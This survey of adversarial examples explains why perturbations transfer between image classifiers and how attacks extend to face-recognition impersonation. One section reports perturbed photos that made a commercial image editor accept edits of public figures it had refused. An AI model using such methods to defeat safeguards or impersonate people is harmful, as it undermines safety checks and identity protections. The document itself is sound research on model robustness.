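Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a shift transfers to a more complex model if that model's internal features preserve enough of the direction between the class averages. The condition held for every model in the table except the convolutional network, which was also the hardest to fool. A simple direction in the data can therefore explain much of the transfer between simple models, but less of the transfer in convolutional networks. The altered digits sometimes contain a faint trace of the other digit, so the perturbation is the visible kind that Tanay and Griffin thought unsurprising.

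### A data set on which transfer fails

Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by slightly altering images of the digits 3 and 7. On the original images, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

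The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A linear model cannot use this product, because neither pixel carries any information by itself, so it still relies on the digit's shape. A quadratic model can multiply the pixels and learns to rely on their product. An attacker can fool the linear model with an ordinary gradient step and the quadratic model by flipping the signs of the two pixels. Neither perturbation works on the other model, so the attacker must combine them to fool both.

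The example is artificial, but it shows that transfer depends on which cues the models use. Neither accuracy nor vulnerability guarantees that two models use the same cues.

### Useful features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) base their explanation of transfer on shared cues. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature φ is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·φ(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

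Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these features are non-robust, meaning that an attacker can reverse them while leaving the visible ones intact. Since non-robust features are properties of the data, different networks are likely to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool all of those networks.

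Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images whose labels all look wrong. They took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and perturbed each training image until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. The perturbations had a 2-norm of at most 0.5, or just over two brightness steps for a typical pixel value. They then relabelled each image with the wrong answer, trained a new network on the relabelled images, and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

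| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In CIFAR-10, "deer" follows "cat" in the list of classes, so every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat. A network that learned only the features people see would label unaltered cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of test images correctly, more than four times the rate expected from guessing. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it recognise unaltered deer.

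This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples come only from overfitting, as Tanay and Griffin suspected when they proposed boundary tilting, because a chance pattern in the training set would not help on new images. In another experiment that counts against this view, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. They started from randomly chosen images and altered each one until it produced nearly the same activity in that network's last hidden layer as a given training image. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.85% under attack with a 2-norm budget of 0.5, compared with 0% under the same attack after ordinary training on the original images.

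To link these features to transfer, they trained five architectures on the relabelled images from the last row. Architectures that did better on the clean test set after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. This would be expected if both results depend on how readily an architecture picks up the ResNet-50's features. But five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could also produce the correlation.

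Ilyas and colleagues regard local linearity as an incomplete explanation, partly because some adversarial examples violate it, but their account is easy to combine with the linear one. When a linear classifier adds up hundreds of weak cues, the total is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label but an attacker can reverse it with tiny changes. Ilyas and colleagues supplement the linear explanation of how small changes add up by explaining why training gives different models similar weights.

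The perturbations in the relabelling experiment might be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to the data. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on one-step perturbations could also classify perturbations made for new images, and they warn that networks may use such patterns as a shortcut. This may explain why a network would learn from the perturbation when the image itself is much more visible. It doesn't explain why the trained network works on clean images, which contain no perturbation.

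### Adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial example contains useful features. He started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. Nakkiran's attack adds a second term to the usual loss on the target class t and minimises

J(f, x + η, t) + average over i of J(fᵢ, x + η, y),

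where f is the first network, the fᵢ are the other ten and y is the true class. The second term penalises any change that would mislead the ten, so the attack has to find weaknesses peculiar to f. He then tried the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, and also repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target.

| Result, at a max-norm budget of 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
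|---|---|---|
| Fools the first network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new network into the same class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on clean images after training on relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The new attack almost always fooled the network it was designed against, but its perturbations rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned the visible content instead and gave clean images the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

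Nakkiran also devised a task whose data, he argues, contain no non-robust features. A network has to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its output on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM failed similarly when it had to fit pure noise.

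Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to Nakkiran in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that his results strengthen their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones from which classifiers learned nothing. When they added his data set to their comparison of architectures, it fell close to the trend line.

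This seems right about transfer. Nakkiran's attack removes whatever the ten other networks would respond to, and what remains has no effect on an eleventh. Their reply is less convincing when it claims that networks trained on their relabelled images follow the perturbations more than the visible content. In Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary max-norm PGD, the network gave clean images the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct one only 23.7%. With 2-norm perturbations, the correct label was slightly ahead, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The attack evidently affects how strongly the useful features show up.

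### Interference between features in superposition

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. In this work, a feature is a property of the image that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if few of them are active at once and their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and all directions have length 1, a later layer that reads feature j receives

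aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small because most of the aᵢ are zero. But an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up. If 99 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker changes each by 0.05 in the most damaging direction, the reading changes by about 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

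Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that store 100 artificial features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, apart from one dip, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both. In real networks, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly and see whether robustness changed. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store.

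Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply the idea to transfer. In their artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes. With seven classes and two units, for example, evenly spaced class directions would be about 51 degrees apart, and evidence for one class would count 62% as much towards each of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer by adjusting evidence for unrelated classes, without changing which class has the most evidence.

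The attacks that PGD found closely matched the theoretically optimal perturbation, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because the main version of the network has no nonlinear units, so the optimum is just the gradient of a linear model, which PGD would be expected to find. The transfer results are more informative. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features became more alike across models.

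Stevinson and colleagues attribute the similarity of these arrangements to correlations in the data, which constrain which features have overlapping directions. They also found the predicted patterns in attacks on vision transformers, a type of deep network, trained on CIFAR-10 and other photographs. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, so the other explanations could also be correct.

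### Which models should share adversarial examples

The accounts make different predictions about transfer:

| Account | Transfer should be common between | Transfer should be rare between |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | Nearly linear models trained on the same task, even with different images | A nearly linear model and a strongly nonlinear one |
| Non-robust features | Models that rely on the same fragile cues, whatever their architecture | Models that learned different cues, or of which one learned to ignore fragile cues |
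| Superposition | Models whose features overlap in similar ways | Models that store the same features in different arrangements |

Two ordinary networks trained on the same photographs satisfy all three conditions in the middle column, so transfer between them does little to show which explanation is right. Varying the architecture and the data separately is more useful. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) did this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* with 60 networks that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. Sharing any one of the architecture, the pretraining data or the final training data made transfer more likely.

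The most important factor depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, sharing the exact architecture mattered most and raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points. The other attack searched for perturbations that still worked after small random shifts, rotations and added noise. For that attack, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered most, adding about 21 and 19 points. Perturbations that survive these changes may rely more on features of the data and less on the quirks of one network, as Nakkiran's two kinds of adversarial example would suggest.

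Adversarially trained networks are a harder case for the non-robust features account, because their training discourages them from using fragile cues. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that perturbations made on such networks transferred better than those made on ordinary ones, even when the attacked models were ordinary. They suggest that adversarial training leads networks to learn similar robust features, which gives them a shared weakness. This does not necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues, since a feature is robust only to changes up to a given size, and Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness steps. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are related, and uses the relationship to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer well.

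## What transfers between image classifiers and what does not

Published transfer rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes within a single paper. The rate depends on the output the attacker wants, the method used to compute the perturbation, the choice of surrogate model, and how closely the surrogate is related to the attacked model.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted transfer on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They used five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on the other four. Changes of less than 2 brightness steps per value fooled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly, so the main experiments used a typical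 change of about 23 steps.

At that size, untargeted perturbations fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. For the targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues picked a class for each photograph unrelated to its contents. The surrogate always gave the chosen class, but the other networks gave it only 0% to 4% of the time, and larger perturbations did not help.

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed by producing any of 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen class. Many classes may also be unreachable in the directions that a simple attack explores. When Liu and colleagues altered one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, no network predicted more than 21 different classes in the resulting plane.

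This is compatible with the results of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose deep and shallow models gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time when both were wrong. Those models had only ten classes, and their errors fell into whichever wrong class was easiest to reach. In the ImageNet plane, all three ResNets likewise first misclassified the fish in the photograph as an orange. Networks tend to misclassify an image as the same nearby class, which is rarely the one an attacker wants.

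Targeted transfer became much more common when Liu and colleagues computed each perturbation on four networks at once. The fifth network then gave the chosen class 11% to 46% of the time. These perturbations were larger, at about 30 steps, but enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations had not helped. The extra surrogates therefore probably explain most of the improvement. Untargeted perturbations computed on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with a typical change of only 17 steps.

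Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. They took this as evidence against the 2015 explanation of transfer, but a small shared component of the gradients may be enough for perturbations to transfer. The perturbations that transferred were more than eleven times as large as those needed to fool the surrogate. By the linear calculation in the previous section, a cosine of 0.09 between the gradients, which looks close to zero, would then be enough if the two models' boundaries are about equally far from the image.

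### Averaging out the surrogate's peculiarities

Suppose that each network's gradient is the sum of a component that all the networks share and a component peculiar to that network. If the peculiar components are independent and equally long, averaging the gradients of k surrogates leaves the shared component intact and shrinks the rest. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a new network is then

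c / √(c + (1 − c)/k),

where c is the cosine between any two single networks. With c = 0.1, four surrogates raise the cosine from 0.10 to 0.18 and shorten the distance the attacker has to go by 43%. However many surrogates he adds, the cosine cannot exceed 0.32. Real gradients are not this tidy, but the calculation helps to explain several methods that improve transfer.

An attack with many steps can have the opposite effect, because it has more chances to follow the surrogate's own quirks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16 brightness steps. These are the success rates of untargeted perturbations computed on Inception v3:

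| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten plain steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues tested twelve pairings of ordinary networks. In ten of the pairings, adversarial examples made with ten plain gradient steps transferred worse than those made with a single step. In the other two, Inception v3 was the attacked model.

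FGSM perturbations may transfer better than iterative ones partly because they are larger. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 intensity levels, while an iterative attack that keeps changing direction moves many pixels by less. The iterative perturbation therefore has a smaller 2-norm under the same max-norm limit.

Momentum makes each step follow a running total of the gradients so far:

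g ← μg + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

Dong and colleagues got the best transfer with a momentum decay factor μ near 1, which gives every earlier gradient nearly equal weight, so the attack averages one network's gradients at several nearby points. They found that successive steps were better aligned with momentum than without it, but they acknowledge that better alignment also makes the whole perturbation longer, which may itself improve transfer.

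*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced another kind of averaging. The attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before computing a gradient, so successive gradients come from different versions of the image. Rotating or flipping the image worked less well.

Momentum and random resizing can average out only what varies between versions of the image. The attack will still exploit any weakness in the surrogate that persists across all versions. An ensemble of surrogates can average out such a weakness if the other members don't share it.

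Extra steps seem to harm transfer mainly when the attack has only one surrogate to fit. Dong and colleagues also computed perturbations on three networks together and tested them on a fourth. Plain iteration then beat the single step in every case, with success rates of 43.5% to 72.1% against 35.9% to 45.7%. Adding momentum raised the rates to between 69.6% and 87.9%. Dong and colleagues compare using several networks to training a model on more data, which helps it generalise.

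Ensembles also weakened an important defence, in which Tramèr and colleagues had trained networks on perturbations transferred from other networks. Momentum attacks from a single ordinary surrogate fooled these networks at most 26% of the time. Attacks from six surrogates, some trained the same way as the attacked network, fooled them 23% to 40% of the time. Two years later, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reported an average success rate of 82% against eight defences for an attack that combined four ordinary surrogates with random resizing and a smoothed gradient.

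### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarially trained networks have steadier gradients near their images than ordinary ones. If noise in the gradient limits transfer, these networks should make better surrogates and gain less from averaging. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found both effects on ImageNet, using a ten-step momentum attack with a limit of 16 brightness steps. Averaged over four attacked networks, the success rate was 44.0% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 76.0% with an adversarially trained one. Random resizing raised the ordinary network's rate to 58.6% but lowered the adversarially trained network's rate to 65.7%.

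Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing skews the gradient on both surrogates. On the ordinary network, averaging out noise more than makes up for this, but the adversarially trained network has little noise to remove. Their gradient measurements support this explanation, though they offer it only as a possible mechanism. Resizing also weakened attacks from adversarially trained surrogates by 7 to 8 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it changed them by no more than 1.5 points.

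Awad and colleagues compared more architectures, adversarially training 36 and choosing a subset for the transfer tests. The surrogates were small versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and a vision transformer, and the attacked networks were eight larger models. Each came in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack used momentum and averaged the gradients along a line from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the attacked networks' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, so lower figures mean the attack transferred better.

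| Attacked networks | Unaltered photographs | Perturbed on ordinary surrogates | Perturbed on adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2% figure, but the adversarially trained networks started with accuracy 14 points lower. Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by 51 or 52 points on both kinds of attacked network. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates lowered it by 45 points on ordinary networks but only 16 on adversarially trained ones, so the choice of surrogate mattered far more against adversarially trained networks.

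Ordinary surrogates sometimes worked better than adversarially trained ones. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of a larger ordinary DenseNet to 8.5%, while attacks made on the adversarially trained version reduced it only to 12.0%. Ordinary surrogates also worked better within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families. This may be because closely related networks share some peculiarities that help the attack.

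Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels influence each network's answer to explain the general advantage. On a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. This fits their suggestion that adversarially trained networks share robust features, but a few illustrations cannot establish it. Steadier gradients could also produce the same transfer results.

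The surrogates were also only mildly robust. Awad and colleagues trained them against changes of 2 brightness steps and then computed perturbations of up to 16. Their mild robustness may have helped the perturbations transfer, since Jiang and Chen found that transfer peaks at a low level of adversarial training and then declines.

### Shared architecture, pretraining and training data

Mamede and colleagues' 60 deepfake detectors combined six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets of manipulated faces. The researchers perturbed 2,000 fake faces by at most 8 brightness steps so that a detector would classify them as real, then tested the perturbed faces on every other detector. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that matched on the other recorded characteristics.

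| What the two detectors share | Increase in success rate, AutoAttack | Increase, attack averaged over random shifts, rotations and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

The averaged attack may exploit fewer quirks of a particular architecture, but Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal features to check.

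Attacks transfer better between detectors that share the same pretraining, even though all the detectors were further trained for their task. With AutoAttack, the average success rate was 12% when the two detectors had the same pretraining and 2% or 3% when they did not. An attacker who starts from the same public network as the developer therefore has an advantage, even if the developer's data are secret.

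The small effect of a shared family also agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues. Their perturbations for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than those made for the two deeper ResNets.

Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Many of the detectors were also mediocre on types of manipulation they had not been trained on, so it is uncertain how well the exact figures apply to better detectors.

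### From public image models to commercial systems

An attacker can also try perturbations on a system he knows very little about. Liu and colleagues did this in 2016 with Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Of the targeted images they made on four surrogate models, 76% received labels unrelated to their contents, and 18% received labels close to the chosen class. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye because Clarifai did not use ImageNet's classes.

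In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tried transfer attacks on systems that answer questions about images in ordinary language. Their surrogates were several public CLIP models, which turn pictures and captions into vectors and place matching pairs close together. The attack perturbs a photograph until its vectors in these models are close to those of a chosen picture or phrase. In most tests, the budget was 8 brightness steps.

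The clearest test of targeted transfer used photographs of ten public figures. Zhang and colleagues perturbed each photograph towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images, and had four systems identify the person in each.

| System | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
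| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

This test excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people. As on ImageNet, untargeted transfer was much more common than targeted transfer, but the targeted rates were far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues got from single surrogates. The untargeted figures are harder to interpret because the comparison includes no results for the unaltered photographs. If a system already failed to recognise someone in the original, that failure would count as a success for the attacker.

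Another test has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues perturbed eight photographs of well-known historical events towards the phrase "fake news" and asked six systems whether the events were real. The average rate of "fake" verdicts ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. But the photographs had been altered, and in a separate test, systems that compared an original with its perturbed version could identify the altered one by its visible noise, so some of the "fake" verdicts may have been reactions to that noise. Perturbing the same photographs towards an unrelated phrase would have tested this.

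The evidence from image editing is stronger because it includes a baseline. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to edit unaltered photographs of ten public figures. When the photographs were perturbed towards AI-generated faces, it accepted 86% of the requests. Most of a random sample of the results still showed the original person, so the perturbation had changed the system's decision about the request more than the picture it produced.

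In the tests with public figures, targeted success was close to zero with perturbations of 4 brightness levels, and much higher at 16 than at 8. More attack steps also helped, with most of the gain in the first 10,000. Dong and colleagues found the opposite with one surrogate and ten plain steps. Zhang and colleagues used several surrogates and randomly altered the image during the attack, so the extra steps probably overfit less to the surrogates' peculiarities. But success against Gemini 3.1 Pro peaked at 10,000 steps and then declined slightly.

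Images containing prominent text were much harder to attack. When the researchers perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the perturbation had no effect on any system they tested. Perturbing the whole screenshot worked better, except when the question directed the system to the text. For pictures of medicine boxes, the researchers raised the budget to 32 steps, but many replies still mentioned the original text.

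The perturbations can also leave visible traces of the target. Zhang and colleagues optimised random noise to match a phrase about Elon Musk smoking, and the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. They conclude that their perturbations encode concepts shared by many models, which would explain why they transfer. The image did not have to stay close to a photograph, so it does not show how visible the target is at 8 steps. But Zhang and colleagues say that some features can be noticeable even at 4 or 8 steps, particularly at high resolution.

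These attacks may therefore work partly by faintly adding the features of another class, a kind of attack that Tanay and Griffin found unsurprising. But people still see the original subject, so the systems are giving far too much weight to the faint features.

Perturbations that make a model misrecognize an image also seem to transfer more easily than those that make it break its rules or follow hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with earlier attempts at the second kind, which transferred unreliably. Changing what an image appears to show requires only that both systems represent images similarly, while controlling a system's behaviour also depends on how that system turns the image into a reply.

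### How measurements mislead

Budgets compared across papers are often unequal in ways that are not obvious. Liu and colleagues measure their 23 steps as a root-mean-square change, while Zhang and colleagues allow no value to change by more than 8 steps. Differences in how software scales pixel values can cause larger errors. Awad and colleagues found that some standard networks expect values between −1 and 1, while others accept values from 0 to 255 and rescale them internally. A budget of 1 is invisible on the 0 to 255 scale but covers half the range from −1 to 1.

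Transfer rates also depend on which images researchers count. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on 72.3% of the photographs and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Counting only the photographs that fooled the surrogate could raise the transfer rate to as much as 39%. The rate for ten plain steps would stay at 22.8%, because that attack always fooled the surrogate. This selection could therefore make the single step's advantage look about three times as large.

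Counting images that the attacked network misclassifies even when unaltered also distorts transfer rates. When Jiang and Chen counted all images, random resizing lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's transfer rate by 10.3 points. When they counted only images that each attacked network had classified correctly, it lowered the rate by 12.1 points. The first method understates the difference because it counts the network's ordinary errors as successes for both attacks. Jiang and Chen also warn against using the same public model as both surrogate and attacked model, since its white-box result would inflate the transfer rate.

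A new attack can look impressive because it was compared with weak baselines. Many recent attacks include random resizing by default, which weakens any baseline that uses an adversarially trained surrogate and can also make a defence look stronger than it is.

Low transfer does not prove that a model is robust, because a transferred attack can largely miss weaknesses that a white-box attack exploits. An adversarially trained DenseNet201 kept 46.6% accuracy against perturbations of 16 steps generated on an ordinary DenseNet121, but a white-box attack with a budget of only 5 steps reduced its accuracy to 9.7%.

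Averaging over surrogates can hide weaknesses. Mamede and colleagues found average transfer rates of 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for their other attack. They then excluded surrogates that had the attacked detector's architecture or its full training data, and counted a fake face as vulnerable if a perturbation from any remaining surrogate worked. On average, 64.5% of the faces were vulnerable. An attacker who could not test these perturbations first would not know which one to use, so 64.5% is an upper limit on his average success rate with them.

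| Factor | Raises transfer | Lowers transfer | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | A chosen, unrelated class | 61–95% against 0–4% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Size of the perturbation | A larger budget | The smallest change that fools the surrogate | Targeted success near zero at 4 steps, much higher at 16 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Attack steps on one surrogate | Momentum | Many plain steps | 48.8% against 22.8% on Inception v4 (Dong and colleagues) |
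| Number of surrogates | Several | One | Chosen class 11–46% against 0–4% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Random resizing | With an ordinary surrogate | With an adversarially trained surrogate | Up 14.6 points, down 10.3 points (Jiang and Chen) |
| Surrogate's training | Mild adversarial training | Ordinary training, unless the models are closely related | 26.6% against 32.9% accuracy left on ordinary networks (Awad and colleagues) |
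| Relation between models | Shared architecture, pretraining or training data | Different ones | 3 to 22 points for each shared factor (Mamede and colleagues) |
| Content of the image | Little text | Prominent text | No success when only the photograph in a news screenshot was perturbed (Zhang and colleagues) |

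## From class labels to face embeddings: how the attack carries over

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes learned in training. A face recognition system usually has to compare photographs instead, because the people it must recognise, such as a company's new employees, were not in its training set. An attacker therefore needs a different loss, and whether the linear explanation still holds is a separate question.

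### Comparing faces without a class layer

Engineers often train a network to identify the thousands of people in a training set, then remove the last layer, which gives one score per person. The output of the layer before it is the embedding, a vector that should be similar for two photographs of the same person, even if that person was not in the training set.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. Verification compares one face with one other, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. Identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out whose it is. In both tasks, software first finds the face in the picture and aligns features such as the eyes. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

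The comparison itself is simple. Let f(x) be the embedding of photograph x, scaled to length 1. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, use the squared distance

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂²

and declare two photographs the same person if D is below a threshold δ. Because both embeddings have length 1, D equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The match threshold can therefore be stated as a largest distance or as a smallest cosine.

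The threshold is a compromise between two kinds of error: accepting a stranger and rejecting the right person. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The genuine accept rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it correctly accepts. A stricter threshold lowers both. At a false accept rate of 0.001, one stranger in a thousand passes verification without altering anything. In identification, the same threshold would produce two or three false matches on average per search of 2,622 stored faces.

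A classifier's last layer multiplies the image's features by the weights learned for each class. A face system instead computes cos θ = f(x)·f(xʳ), where xʳ is the stored reference photograph, so the reference embedding f(xʳ) takes the place of the learned weights. This last step is still linear, and a perturbation still has to pass through all the earlier layers to reach it. But the attacker now has to move one score across a fixed threshold, rather than make a wrong class score higher than every other class.

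### Losses that keep people apart

The ordinary softmax loss trains a network to rank the right person first. Face recognition also needs embeddings of the same person to be close together and embeddings of different people to be far apart.

FaceNet learns this directly from three photographs at a time, using the triplet loss. Two photographs, a and p, show the same person, and the third, n, shows someone else. The loss is

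max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α),

which is zero only if the stranger is farther away than the second photograph of the same person by at least the margin α.

CosFace and ArcFace, two later networks, keep a class layer during training but make the task harder. They scale the embedding and every class's weight vector to length 1, so the logit for a class is s·cos θ, where s is a constant and θ is the angle between the two vectors. For the correct class only, CosFace replaces cos θ with cos θ − m, and ArcFace replaces it with cos(θ + m). If ArcFace's margin m is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, a face 40 degrees from its own class vector gets the same score as one 69 degrees away would without the margin. Training therefore keeps pulling the face closer to its class vector even when it would already be classified correctly without the margin.

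These margins are measured between embeddings, but the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. A wide gap between two people's embeddings gives little protection against adversarial examples if a tiny change to the photograph moves its embedding a long way. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the most accurate face networks were not substantially more robust.

### FGSM with two photographs

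For dodging, the attacker starts with a photograph x and a reference xʳ of the same person and tries to increase the distance between their embeddings. For impersonation, xʳ shows the victim, and he tries to decrease it. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the two problems are

dodging: maximise D(x′, xʳ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

impersonation: minimise D(x′, xʳ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

FGSM needs only this new loss. With a max-norm budget, the altered photographs are

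dodging: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓD(x, xʳ)),

impersonation: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓD(x, xʳ)).

Neither formula uses a class label, so the attack works on people the network never saw in training. The iterative version takes several smaller steps using the same loss, as PGD does.

Dodging with FGSM fails if the attacker uses the same photograph as both x and xʳ, a complication that does not arise when attacking a classifier. The distance is then zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and FGSM leaves the photograph unchanged. The attacker can avoid this by using a second photograph of the same person, as Yang and colleagues did, or by starting from a slightly randomised copy of the first.

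A random start works because it gives the attack a nonzero gradient to follow. For a small change η, the embedding moves by about Aη, where A is the matrix of the embedding's slopes with respect to the pixels, so its squared distance from the original is about ‖Aη‖². The gradient of the squared distance is zero at η = 0, but after a random change ρ it is about 2AᵀAρ, which gives more weight to the directions that move the embedding most. The embedding can therefore respond linearly even though the squared distance has no slope at the original image.

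### A worked example

In RobFR, the threshold for ArcFace is a squared distance of 1.432, which corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 1.432/2 = 0.284. Measurements in *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) imply that the average cosine between strangers' embeddings is close to 0 for well-trained networks, so it is realistic to suppose that the attacker and victim start at 0. To impersonate the victim, the attacker then has to raise the cosine by 0.284.

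To first order, FGSM raises the cosine by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. With a budget of 8/255 on the 37,632 values of a 112-by-112-pixel colour photograph, the rise is

(8/255) × 37,632 × (mean gradient magnitude) ≈ 1,181 × (mean gradient magnitude).

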